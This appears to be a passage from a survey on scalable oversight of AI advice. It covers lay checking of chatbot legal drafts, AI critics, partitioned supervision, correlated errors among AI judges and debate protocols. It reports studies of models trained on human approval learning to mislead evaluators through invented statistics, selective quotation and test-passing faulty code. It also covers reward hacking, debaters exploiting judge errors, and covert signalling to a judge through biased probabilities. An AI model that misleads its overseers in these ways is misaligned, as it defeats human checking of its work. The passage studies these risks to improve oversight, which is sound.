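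Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods, on questions with two possible answers, and their participants may have varied in how hard they tried, so they do not conclude that scalable oversight is hopeless. Expert judges or stronger methods might do better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also old models, and a newer one would get more of these questions right.

### Automation bias and confirmation bias

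Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes. A client who signs a will because a computer drafted it shows automation bias. If she believes that her stepchildren will inherit and gives weight only to web pages that seem to agree, she shows confirmation bias, whether the belief came from a chatbot or from her sister.

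Both could have affected the main experiment. People may have believed GPT-4's answer because it came from a capable machine, and then read their search results in light of that belief. The experiment cannot separate the two effects, because nobody saw the same answers attributed to a human.

Some of the rise in confidence may have been reasonable. Suppose an AI system is right 75% of the time, and a search turns up contrary evidence for 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. If a search finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right goes up from 75% to about 80%. A careful person would therefore become slightly more confident in many wrong answers too. But a search this weak cannot justify 100% confidence, which one participant wrote that they could have given after finding nothing to dispute GPT-4's answer.

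Hiding who or what wrote an answer would reduce automation bias. A better remedy for confirmation bias is to look for the best case against the answer before looking for support. The preliminary experiment offers some evidence for this, since people who had read both sides were better at rejecting the model's wrong answers.

### Answers that training has made more convincing

The wrong answers in these experiments were mostly ordinary mistakes. A model that learns from human ratings could learn to make its mistakes harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small models, one that answered questions about the QuALITY stories and one that wrote programs.

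The researchers trained the models to score well on substitutes for human ratings. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such stories and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the score depended on passing two simple tests, because students in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way. People then judged answers from before and after the training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

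| Task and training signal | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more accurate. After the model received one kind of training, people choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Lack of effort does not explain this, because people used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

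Before the training, people often caught obvious errors of cause and effect and arguments that began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model contradicted itself less. It also invented statistics that people found convincing and quoted real passages selectively, which could mislead even someone who looked up the quotation. The faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the checker had written.

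A later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, gives good reason to doubt that ordinary training caused these changes. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found that it had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

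Chandna and colleagues repeated the story training with general chatbot preferences, using a newer model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the part with human judges or test the other two kinds of training. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but think the original study gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

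Although the people in Wen and colleagues' study could consult the whole story, the results still show that people in a hurry accept more wrong answers when the arguments become more persuasive, whatever made them so. There is also some separate evidence that training on approval can encourage misleading language. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the share of a model's answers that received the top rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%, after such training. Its answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements that gave a false impression.

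### What a lay checker can and cannot find

Contradictions are the fault that lay people can most clearly find. They helped participants reject GPT-3.5's wrong answers, and they exposed many bad arguments in Wen and colleagues' study before the training removed the contradictions. A client can ask the same question in two fresh conversations and compare the replies. If the replies conflict, at least one is wrong, but she learns much less if they agree, because a chatbot can repeat the same mistake.

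She can also find out whether a source exists and contains the words the chatbot attributes to it. Bowman and colleagues' participants did this with stories they had no time to read, and the cabin crew member who sued Ryanair could have done it with the nine cases he cited. But she has to open the source. The people in Wen and colleagues' study who believed the invented statistics had the text they needed on the screen and three minutes to use it.

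A client needs only the draft and her own instructions to check names and dates or to notice that something she asked for is missing. None of these experiments measured how well people do this with a will, though such a check would have caught the friend who was both a beneficiary and a witness. But people in Zheng and colleagues' study often accepted recommendations that broke a requirement shown on their screen, so a client should check the draft against her requirements one at a time.

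A checker without legal expertise may miss a clause's legal effect even after researching it. Two of the four subjects in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment were areas of law, and after 20 minutes of research, people were no more accurate overall than GPT-4. A client who looks up "all former wills" may find several pages explaining revocation clauses and become more confident that hers is harmless, without learning what it does to her Irish will.

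Relevance is hard to judge for a similar reason. The filing Judge Wilson received, for example, was accurate but irrelevant. The selective quotations in Wen and colleagues' study posed the same problem on a smaller scale, because the quoted words were in the story but did not support the answer.

Omissions that the client does not know about are probably the hardest to catch. The evidence is indirect, because the main experiments asked people to judge an answer they were given, not to notice what was missing. But the students without legal training in *LexPilot* left out many central facts, and people who do not know which facts matter are unlikely to notice when a draft leaves them out. A client can see that the £10,000 she asked to leave her friend is missing, but she will not notice the lack of a clause saying who inherits if her daughter dies first unless she already knows that a will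 can have one.

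## Using AI critiques and smaller questions to check an answer

An AI system can point out faults that a client could confirm but would not have found herself. It writes short critiques of an answer, each naming a specific fault, and a person decides whether each fault is real. Another approach splits one hard judgement into smaller questions that a person can answer. Both approaches work only if checking the critiques or answering the smaller questions is easier than judging the whole answer.

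### Critiques that a person can confirm

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model to summarise what a passage says about a topic and to criticise such summaries. They then asked people to list every fault they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight critiques from the model.

Some summaries contained a flaw the writer had planted to mislead readers. People working alone found the flaw 27% of the time, and people with the critiques found it 45% of the time without taking much longer. Most of the model's critiques pointed to something the summary had left out, the kind of fault lay readers find hardest to notice.

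To measure false alarms, Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge every critique that people submitted. The writers accepted 73% of critiques from people working alone and 71% of those from people with help. People with help submitted more critiques, so valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and false alarms rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39.

OpenAI applied the method to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). It paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The programmers then rated critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they already knew about at least one bug. OpenAI used the ratings to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4. CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than paid reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python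 and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Raters preferred its critiques to the reviewers' more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Its longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer invented ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they contributed largely by rejecting false alarms. An experienced programmer can recognize false alarms in a critique of code, but a client without legal training would struggle to recognize them in a critique of a will.

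Current models still raise many false alarms. *PaperCritic* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, measures recall, the share of real faults that a review mentions, and precision, the share of its complaints that are justified. If a paper has ten faults and a review lists 30, of which nine are real, its recall is 90% and its precision is 30%. The study found that the most advanced models, including Claude Opus 5, generally had high recall but low precision because they added unsupported claims. A much smaller model trained for the task beat Claude Opus 5 by six percentage points on a score that combines the two measures. GPT-5.4 did the grading, so this result relies on an AI judge, although a small comparison by human readers supported it.

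Long lists of faults can also direct a reader's attention. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) compares human and model critiques of photographs. In its published examples, people wrote 21 to 84 words and tended to pick out what mattered, while models wrote 83 to 179 words and covered most aspects of the picture, whatever the photographer had asked. A small feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests that a detailed AI critique influences which issues human supervisors notice. A client should therefore read the draft herself before asking for critiques.

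If a critic finds no flaws in an answer, that is only weak evidence that the answer is sound. Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of using a model to choose among several answers. The model either scored each answer for whether it had any flaws or wrote a critique that a person then assessed. Choosing by score gave better answers than choosing by critique, so the model could detect some flaws that it did not describe in its critiques. Larger models did not consistently close the gap.

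A critic can help a system stronger than itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), stronger models improved their answers after receiving critiques from weaker ones. Bad critiques were much less useful. When the strong model had 16 attempts at a problem, it was slightly less likely to get at least one right with the worst critiques than with no critiques. A client would still have to recognise which of the 16 attempts was right.

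### One contract clause, checked both ways

Suppose a woman in England paid a builder £18,000 for a new roof on her home. The contract contains this clause: "Claims for defective work must reach the Builder in writing within 12 months of completion. The Builder will pay no more than £5,000 in total for defective work." Two years later the roof leaks and causes £9,000 of damage. A chatbot tells her that she can claim £5,000. She asks another model to list the faults in this answer, and it produces three critiques:

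- The answer ignores the 12-month deadline, which passed a year ago.
- The answer assumes that the clause binds her, but consumer law may override it.
- The whole contract is void because nobody witnessed the signatures.

She can confirm the critique about the deadline with only the contract and a calendar. She can look up the Consumer Rights Act 2015 to see that it restricts how far a business can limit its liability to a consumer for careless work, as the critique about consumer law requires her to check, but applying the Act to her clause is harder. The critique about witnesses is wrong, because an ordinary building contract does not need any, but she might believe it if she has just learned that a will needs two.

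The critique she can confirm most easily could leave her worse off, because the fault it identifies can be real without deciding the answer. If she accepts the point about the deadline and gives up on the point about consumer law, she will conclude that she can claim nothing, when she may be entitled to more than £5,000.

She could instead split the problem into smaller questions:

1. Was the builder acting as a business, and was she a private customer?
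2. Did careless work cause the leak?
3. What does the Act say about terms that limit liability for careless work?
4. Does that rule apply to the deadline or the £5,000 limit?

She can answer the question about herself and the builder, and a surveyor can answer the one about the leak. A model can quote the Act, and she can compare the quotation with the official text. Whether the rule applies to her clause is still a legal question, but she can split that question again. For example, it matters under the Act whether the £5,000 limit would stop her recovering the price she paid, and her receipt shows that she paid far more.

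In 2018 Paul Christiano and two colleagues proposed iterated amplification, a way of training AI systems by splitting hard questions into smaller ones. A person answers a hard question with help from a model that handles the smaller ones. Developers then train a new model to produce the same final answer in one step. If the new model can assess a contract clause, it can handle the smaller questions in a review of the whole contract, and developers can train the next model on the answers that the person and the model produce together.

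Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in the same year. In this method a model helps people score answers, whereas in iterated amplification it helps produce them. Developers might first train a model to find the relevant section of an Act, a task that people can check. Raters would use that model to help them score assessments of whole clauses. Their scores would train a reward model, which would then be used to train a system that assesses clauses. That system would help raters score reviews of whole contracts. Saunders and colleagues describe critiques as a simple form of such assistance.

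Both proposals need a good list of smaller questions. The woman with the roof would probably not think to ask whether the law treats her as a consumer. A model or an expert's rubric could supply that question, but she couldn't tell whether the list was complete. In Recchia and colleagues' study, people given guiding questions from GPT-4 did no better than people without them. Errors also accumulate. If an answer depends on eight smaller answers, each is right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all eight will be right only about 66% of the time. Some judgements are also hard to split into smaller questions. Whether the builder took reasonable care may depend on the weather, the materials and the state of the old roof together.

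### Specialists who can only rule answers out

A hard problem may need knowledge from more fields than any one person has mastered. A specialist in one of those fields can still rule out some answers. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what is wrong with a patient but can often say that it is not heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from many such partial judgements, without an answer key.

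Suppose an advice charity uses a chatbot to sort clients' problems into employment, housing, debt and immigration. For each problem, the charity picks one of its four specialists at random and asks only, "Does this belong to your field?" A "yes" identifies the right category, while a "no" rules out one wrong category. Because the charity picks the specialist at random, each wrong category is equally likely to be ruled out.

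Let K be the number of possible answers and A the chatbot's accuracy. Among the problems where the specialist said "no", the chatbot is wrong on a share 1 − A. Each time it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong answers, so the chance that the specialist has ruled out that particular one is 1/(K − 1). When the chatbot is right, a competent specialist never rules out its answer. The rate r at which the chatbot's answer is the ruled-out one is therefore

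r = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and rearranging gives

A = 1 − (K − 1) × r

If there are four possible answers and the specialists rule out the chatbot's answer 10% of the time, the chatbot's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 0.70. In 1,000 such problems, it would make 300 mistakes, and the specialists would catch 100 of those 300.

A ruled-out answer carries less information than a known right answer. To estimate accuracy equally precisely, the charity needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many ruled-out answers as it would right answers, where K is the number of possible answers and A is the accuracy. In this example, that is about 3.9 times as many. With 1,000 ruled-out answers, the accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 76%.

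The method becomes much less precise when there are many possible answers and the system is often wrong. On a medical exam, 300 ruled-out answers gave an average accuracy estimate of 92.7% for GPT-5-nano, the same as its score against the full answer key. But when a model sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, ruled-out answers gave an estimate of 10.8%, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, while known answers gave 19.4%. Combining a few known answers with many ruled-out ones gave steadier results.

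No specialists took part in these tests. Yin and colleagues generated each "no" from the known right answer, so the simulated specialists never made mistakes and always ruled out wrong answers evenly. Real specialists who choose which answer to reject will not spread their rejections evenly. If they always reject an absurd option the chatbot never picks, r is zero and a chatbot with a true accuracy of 70% appears perfect. If they always reject the tempting wrong answer it did pick, r is 0.30 and the estimate falls to 10%. The assumption of evenness also fails if the charity has no immigration specialist, or if the fields overlap, as when a client faces eviction because of a debt.

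Occasional mistakes distort the estimate less. If specialists wrongly reject 5% of the problems from their own field but are otherwise reliable, the estimate for the same chatbot falls from 70% to about 67%.

The result is an average over many questions with a fixed set of answers. The charity could use it to choose between two chatbots, but the woman with the leaking roof could not learn from it whether the advice about her clause was right.

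### When AI systems judge each other

An institution with thousands of answers to check may want to have one AI system grade another without human involvement. The two systems then need to make different mistakes, because a grader will not detect a mistake that it also makes.

A simple measure of shared mistakes starts with how often two systems are both right or both wrong. Two accurate systems will agree often by chance. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. The measure is

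k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two systems are in fact both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A k of 0 means their errors overlap no more than by chance, and 1 means they always fail together.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to distinguish different wrong answers and to use the probability a model gives to each option. They then asked nine models to judge other models' answers as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the other models' accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice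 versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right only 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

Earlier studies found that models favour their own answers when judging. One remedy is to use a judge from a different developer, but Goel and colleagues' results suggest that this is not enough if the two models tend to make similar mistakes. In a separate analysis of 130 models, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. A panel of several advanced models may therefore provide less independent checking than its size suggests. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice tests of older, mostly open models, so it does not show how similar the mistakes of today's best chatbots are in legal advice.

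In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the exam that Polish lawyers take to join the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes about public contracts. The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, but none passed the written part, in which candidates draft a judgment. AI systems also graded the written work, and their assessments often differed from the official committee's. The study covered only one exam and three models that are now old, and newer ones might pass. Its results are still a reason to compare an AI grader with the committee on the same papers before replacing the committee.

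*Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* found that AI judges preferred the most advanced models' critiques to people's in most comparisons, although the models' critiques were less selective. An institution that relied on such a judge to improve its critics might miss this difference and get longer lists of faults that are no better.

### AI systems that read contracts for consumers

Few people read the terms they accept when they subscribe to a streaming service, so even an imperfect AI reader might help them. *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (Arbel and Becher, 2022) describes "smart readers", AI tools that simplify a contract, adapt the explanation to the user, interpret particular terms and compare the contract with others.

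In *How Smart are Smart Readers?*, Arbel and Becher (2023) tested how well models could simplify real contracts and privacy policies. The simplified versions were 66.9% shorter and took almost 15 minutes less to read. Arbel and Becher judged that the models kept most of the essential information but sometimes misstated legal terms or gave a misleading impression. They concluded that the tools could not replace a lawyer but could help with everyday purchases that nobody would consult a lawyer about.

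Some of the errors were small changes in wording that had large effects. Arbel's (2024) summary of the study cites a Netflix clause that makes payments non-refundable "to the extent permitted by the applicable law". GPT-4 left out the qualification, so a customer with a legal right to a refund might think she had none. The simplified version of a Wall Street Journal arbitration clause omitted the customer's right to complain to government agencies. Both versions were easier to read than the originals, and nothing in them would have alerted a lay reader to the omissions.

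Anyone who compared the versions line by line could spot the missing words, but the tool is meant to save her from reading the original. As a compromise, she could use the simplified version to find the terms she cares about, such as refunds, and then read only those clauses in the contract. She would also be checking the simplified version where a mistake would harm her most.

In another test, Arbel and Becher identified 11 traps for unwary customers in Spotify's terms and looked for them in two models' simplified versions. Both models covered most of the traps but missed different ones, so a customer who read both versions would have learned more than from either alone. A second summary helps because the customer can look up any point it adds in the contract. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

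Arbel's (2022) summary of the earlier article distinguishes isolated errors from correlated ones. If one customer's AI reader misunderstands a refund clause, only she is affected, but if millions of customers use the same model, they may all make the same mistake. A company could even word its contract so that a popular AI reader would describe a harsh term as harmless, testing the wording on the model as often as it likes before any customer sees it. Using a second reader built on the same model would not protect the customer.

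### Whether a second chatbot adds evidence

The woman with the leaking roof might ask two chatbots whether the £5,000 limit binds her. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on such yes-or-no questions. How much she learns from their agreement depends on k, the overlap in their errors.

| Overlap in errors (k) | How often they agree | How often the agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% |
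| 0.5 | 84% | 86% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

If the two chatbots' errors are unrelated (k = 0), agreement raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 94%. If k is 0.5, agreement raises it only to 86%, and if they always fail together, the second chatbot adds nothing. Goel and colleagues' results make a k of zero unlikely, but a lay person cannot find out what k is for her question. She should treat agreement as modest support at most, and take any disagreement to a solicitor.

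She can avoid some of the overlap by using models from different developers and asking each one in a new conversation, without including the other's answer. If she wants a model to critique an answer, she should leave out where it came from, so that the model isn't told the answer is its own. She should also ask for specific faults, with the clause or section of the Act that supports each one, so that she has something to check, which a bare "yes, this is correct" would not give her.

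Two chatbots can also both be wrong because of what the user told them. If the client with the will never mentions that her husband is a joint owner of her house, both may approve the gift of it, however different the models are. She could get a copy of the official record of who owns the house for about the price of a coffee or two, and that record does not depend on what she remembered to type.

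## Judging a debate between two AI systems

There is no official record to settle whether a critique is sound, as there is for who owns a house. One of the three critiques of the advice about the roof was wrong, and the woman might well have believed it. Another AI system could criticise that critique, and the first system could reply. In a debate, two systems continue this exchange until they reach a point that the judge can decide for herself.

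### Narrowing a dispute to one line

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks as the winner the system that gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train the systems by having them play this game against each other many times, much as programs have learned to play Go.

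Suppose a tenant emailed her landlord two months' notice to leave her flat early, and wants to know whether the notice counts. One system, called Alice as in Irving and colleagues' paper, answers that it does, because clause 9 of her agreement allows her to leave on two months' written notice. The other, Bob, answers that it does not, because clause 21 requires notices to go by post. Alice replies that clause 21 covers only notices from the landlord. Bob replies that the clause's first line covers notices from "either party". The tenant reads that line in the agreement and decides for Bob if those words are there.

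She did not have to read the other clauses, or know that agreements often have one about notices. But she is relying on what Alice left out. If the landlord had agreed to accept email, a strong debater would have mentioned it, so Alice's silence is some evidence that he had not. But if the tenant never told either system about his message, the silence is not evidence.

Irving and colleagues imagine the same process for a proof thousands of pages long. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one lemma, then to one step in its proof, until they reach an inference simple enough for the judge to check even if she does not know what the terms mean. For this to work, a debater has to lose as soon as the opponent refutes any one of its points. A judge may be tempted to ignore this unusual rule if the debater's other points were more convincing.

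In the proposed game, each system chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, whereas a lawyer has to argue for the client. Researchers who test debate usually assign one system the false answer to see whether the judge is misled. The method depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say that only experiments can show where this is true.

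### What the theory promises

To find the hardest questions that debate could settle in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that has to work quickly, in the sense used earlier for P and NP. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in P. If one AI system proposes answers for it to check, it can answer the questions in NP. If two AI systems debate, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

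A debate about prime numbers shows how a judge can catch an error without checking all the work. There are 78,498 primes below one million, but suppose Alice claims there are 78,500. The judge has no time to count them and asks Alice how many lie in each half of the range. If her two figures add up to 78,500, at least one is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 20 rounds only one number is left, and Alice is wrong about whether it is prime, so the judge only has to do some addition and test a single number.

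The result assumes that play is optimal, so Bob always finds the wrong half, and that the judge is right about the last step. Irving and colleagues describe the argument as only an analogy, and they worry about human judges in particular. People tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. A tenant who is certain that email always counts may not be willing to let clause 21 change her mind.

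### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob could expose the false count because he knew how many primes each half contained. An honest debater who lacks such knowledge can face what researchers working on debate in 2020 called the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Suppose Alice argues that a dead man's estate can pay all its debts, and supports this with 10,000 entries from his accounts, one of which is false. Bob has good reason to doubt the total but does not know which entry is wrong. If he has time to check 500 of them, he has a 5% chance of finding the false one. The judge has no good rule to follow. If she accepts every argument in which Bob finds no fault, she will probably accept this one. If she rejects long arguments whenever Bob has doubts, she will also reject true ones.

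*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem for one kind of argument. Alice carries out a complete procedure step by step, and Bob may stop her at any step he thinks is wrong. The judge then examines only that step. The steps can include questions of human judgement, where the debaters predict people's answers and the judge asks real people. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computing, even against a far more powerful liar, and the judge needs very little. But someone on the honest side must be able to go through the whole procedure, so Bob would need time for all 10,000 entries.

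Even a single check may require the judge to collect many answers if people would not all answer the question in the same way. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a version of debate in which Alice states the probability of a "yes" at each step. If Bob disputes her figure, the judge collects a sample of answers. The number needed does not grow with the length of the debate, but it depends on how sensitive the final result is to small changes in the steps. For a fairly insensitive procedure, the formula gives 192 × 150² × log 100 answers, or about 20 million with natural logarithms. Proofs like this one usually overestimate the number needed by a wide margin, so far fewer might be enough in practice.

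*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals with the case where Bob cannot find the flaw. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob only has to estimate the probability that each is true. To win, Alice has to pick one of them and show that Bob's estimate for it is wrong. In the dispute about the estate, Bob could give each entry a 99.99% chance of being correct. If errors in the entries are independent, the chance that all 10,000 are correct is 37%, so the judge has no reason to accept the total.

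The protocol's guarantee covers only "stable" arguments, whose conclusions do not change when the estimates are slightly off. Alice's argument is unstable. If each entry had a 99.999% chance of being correct, the chance that they all are would be only 90%, and nobody could tell by looking at an entry whether its chance was 99.999% or 100%. An honest Alice would need a stable argument, for example that the assets exceed the debts by so much that a few false entries would not matter. Some true claims may have no such argument.

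### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how many bits of a debate the judge must read. In their method, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and Bob points to one that does not follow. The judge reads which step Bob means, the result Alice gave for it, and the two inputs to that step. If the computation has s steps, this takes at most

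log₂(s) + 3

bits. A computation of a million steps needs 23 bits, and one of a trillion steps needs 43. More generally, if a debate of moderate length can settle a question, the judge's reading needs to grow only with the logarithm of the question's length.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a question one million bits long needs at least 20 queries whenever the answer depends on every bit. Their conclusion that around 20 are enough, however complex the problem, is too optimistic as a general figure, because 20 is only the minimum. A long computation may need more, though even 43 bits is very little to read.

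A bit is also much less than a human judgement. Most of the 23 bits only identify which step Bob has chosen, and the step is as simple as "both inputs are 1, so the output is 1". Deciding whether a builder took reasonable care is much harder. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and they leave open whether debates between real language models would need so few queries. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) instead counts the questions put to human judgement. It proposes a protocol that adapts to the question being debated, since an easy one may need fewer human judgements than the worst case.

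When the judge checks only one step, the verdict depends entirely on whether she judges that step correctly. Suppose she judges 99% of possible last steps correctly and always gets the other 1% wrong. If debates ended at random steps, she would be right 99% of the time. But a dishonest debater can choose where to put the falsehood, so it can mislead her by finding just one step she gets wrong.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) calls exploiting such errors "judge hacking". It cites theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues, who suggest a jury with varied members as a possible remedy. Extra judges, like a second chatbot, help only if they make different mistakes from the first.

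### Winning honestly and still steering the judge

Even a judge who always reaches the right verdict may form other beliefs during a debate. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can use only true evidence to prove that it is, while choosing evidence that suggests poor maintenance caused the damage. The judge, who was asked only about safety, may then form a view about who is to blame.

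Bob could do the same to the tenant. He could win on clause 21 while quoting only the passages that make her landlord look dishonest. Every quotation would be accurate, but she might then refuse a fair offer from the landlord.

Holland and colleagues prove that something like this can happen in the version of debate where Alice states a probability at each step. The judge has to tolerate small errors in these figures, because even an honest debater can only estimate them. Alice can therefore slightly raise every figure to signal one thing, or slightly lower them all to signal another. The information this conveys grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until she has conveyed the whole message.

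In the example that needed 20 million answers, the proof allows a shift of up to 0.04 percentage points with almost no effect on who wins. With shifts that small, Alice would need roughly a few million steps to make her signal clear. She could therefore signal only slowly, but ordinary language probably gives a debater much more freedom than a single number does.

As a partial remedy, Bob could also challenge a steady drift over many steps. A bias too small to detect in one figure shows up in the average of several hundred, and 256 steps would be enough to catch a shift of 0.04 points. With this rule, an unbiased Alice with a true claim would still win at least 60% of the time, while a biased one would win at most once in 150 debates. The judge would have more to check, and Alice could still try a smaller shift.

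These results are about how much information a transcript contains. Holland and colleagues ran no experiment, so they have not shown that a human judge would notice the signal or change her mind because of it.

### Experiments in which the debaters had hidden evidence

The simplest way to test debate is to let the debaters see something that the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues showed two programs a picture of a handwritten digit. One claimed the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to a third program, the judge. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, and picked the honest side 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels.

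Later experiments used stories instead of a picture. Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories the judges could not read, and debate helped both human and model judges. They also found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar benefit from training the debaters.

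Kenton and colleagues (2024) also gave model judges problems in mathematics, coding and logic that the judges could see in full. Debate's advantage over consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it, was smaller on these problems. Debate also did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate also loses some of its advantage when judges can read the story. Part of the earlier gain may therefore have come from debaters finding the relevant passage, which is useful but does not show that the judge can assess a hard argument.

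### People judging unfamiliar facts

Carro and colleagues relied on people's lack of specialist knowledge instead of hiding documents from them. This puts people closer to the position of a client with a legal draft. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it supported research into them and then decided they were not viable.

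Some participants chose a statement, read a three-round debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again. Others questioned a single consultant, also Claude Opus 4.5, which had to defend whichever statement the researchers gave it. Nobody was allowed to look anything up.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
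| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Started wrong, changed to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Started right, changed to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence, before → after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The improvement under debate was statistically significant (p = .028), and scores did not improve under consultancy. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so its score could have risen by luck. Its final score was also not far above chance. Someone tossing a coin for each of the 92 questions would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time.

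The better evidence that debate, unlike consultancy, helped people tell which side was true comes from who changed their minds. After a debate, 35% of the people who had been wrong switched, compared with 11% of those who had been right. After a consultancy, 41% of those who had been wrong switched and 44% of those who had been right, yet people still became more confident.

Consultancy may look worse here than it would in ordinary use. The consultant often had to argue for a false statement, whereas a chatbot normally gives the answer its training makes most likely. The experiment shows that people learn more from two opposing advocates than from one who may have been assigned a falsehood, but not that a client would do better with a debate than with a chatbot's ordinary answer.

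Carro and colleagues also tested whether people who had read a debate did better on a different question about the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the related one. They describe this as a benefit that transfers, but the p-value, adjusted for the number of tests, was 1.0, so the result is no evidence of transfer. With only 89 participants, though, a real effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

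The highest score in the study was 65.3%, for groups of three whose votes counted in proportion to their confidence. The researchers formed these 72 groups afterwards from participants who had read the same debate but voted separately. The weighted vote was right in 47 groups, compared with 33 before the debate (p = .028). A simple majority vote did almost as well, with 45 groups right. When people actually discussed a debate in small groups, their accuracy stayed at about 62%, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

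An institution might make better use of judges' confidence by relying only on the more confident verdicts and sending the other questions to an expert. Among people who judged alone after a debate, including those who later joined a discussion, 61% were right. Only 28% put their confidence at 85 or more, and 75% of that group were right, so a quarter of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

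### Models as judges

Human judges are expensive, so developers would like to use a weaker AI model in their place. When Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to models, the results were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably had most of the facts already, so a debate could add little and might lead them to abandon a right answer.

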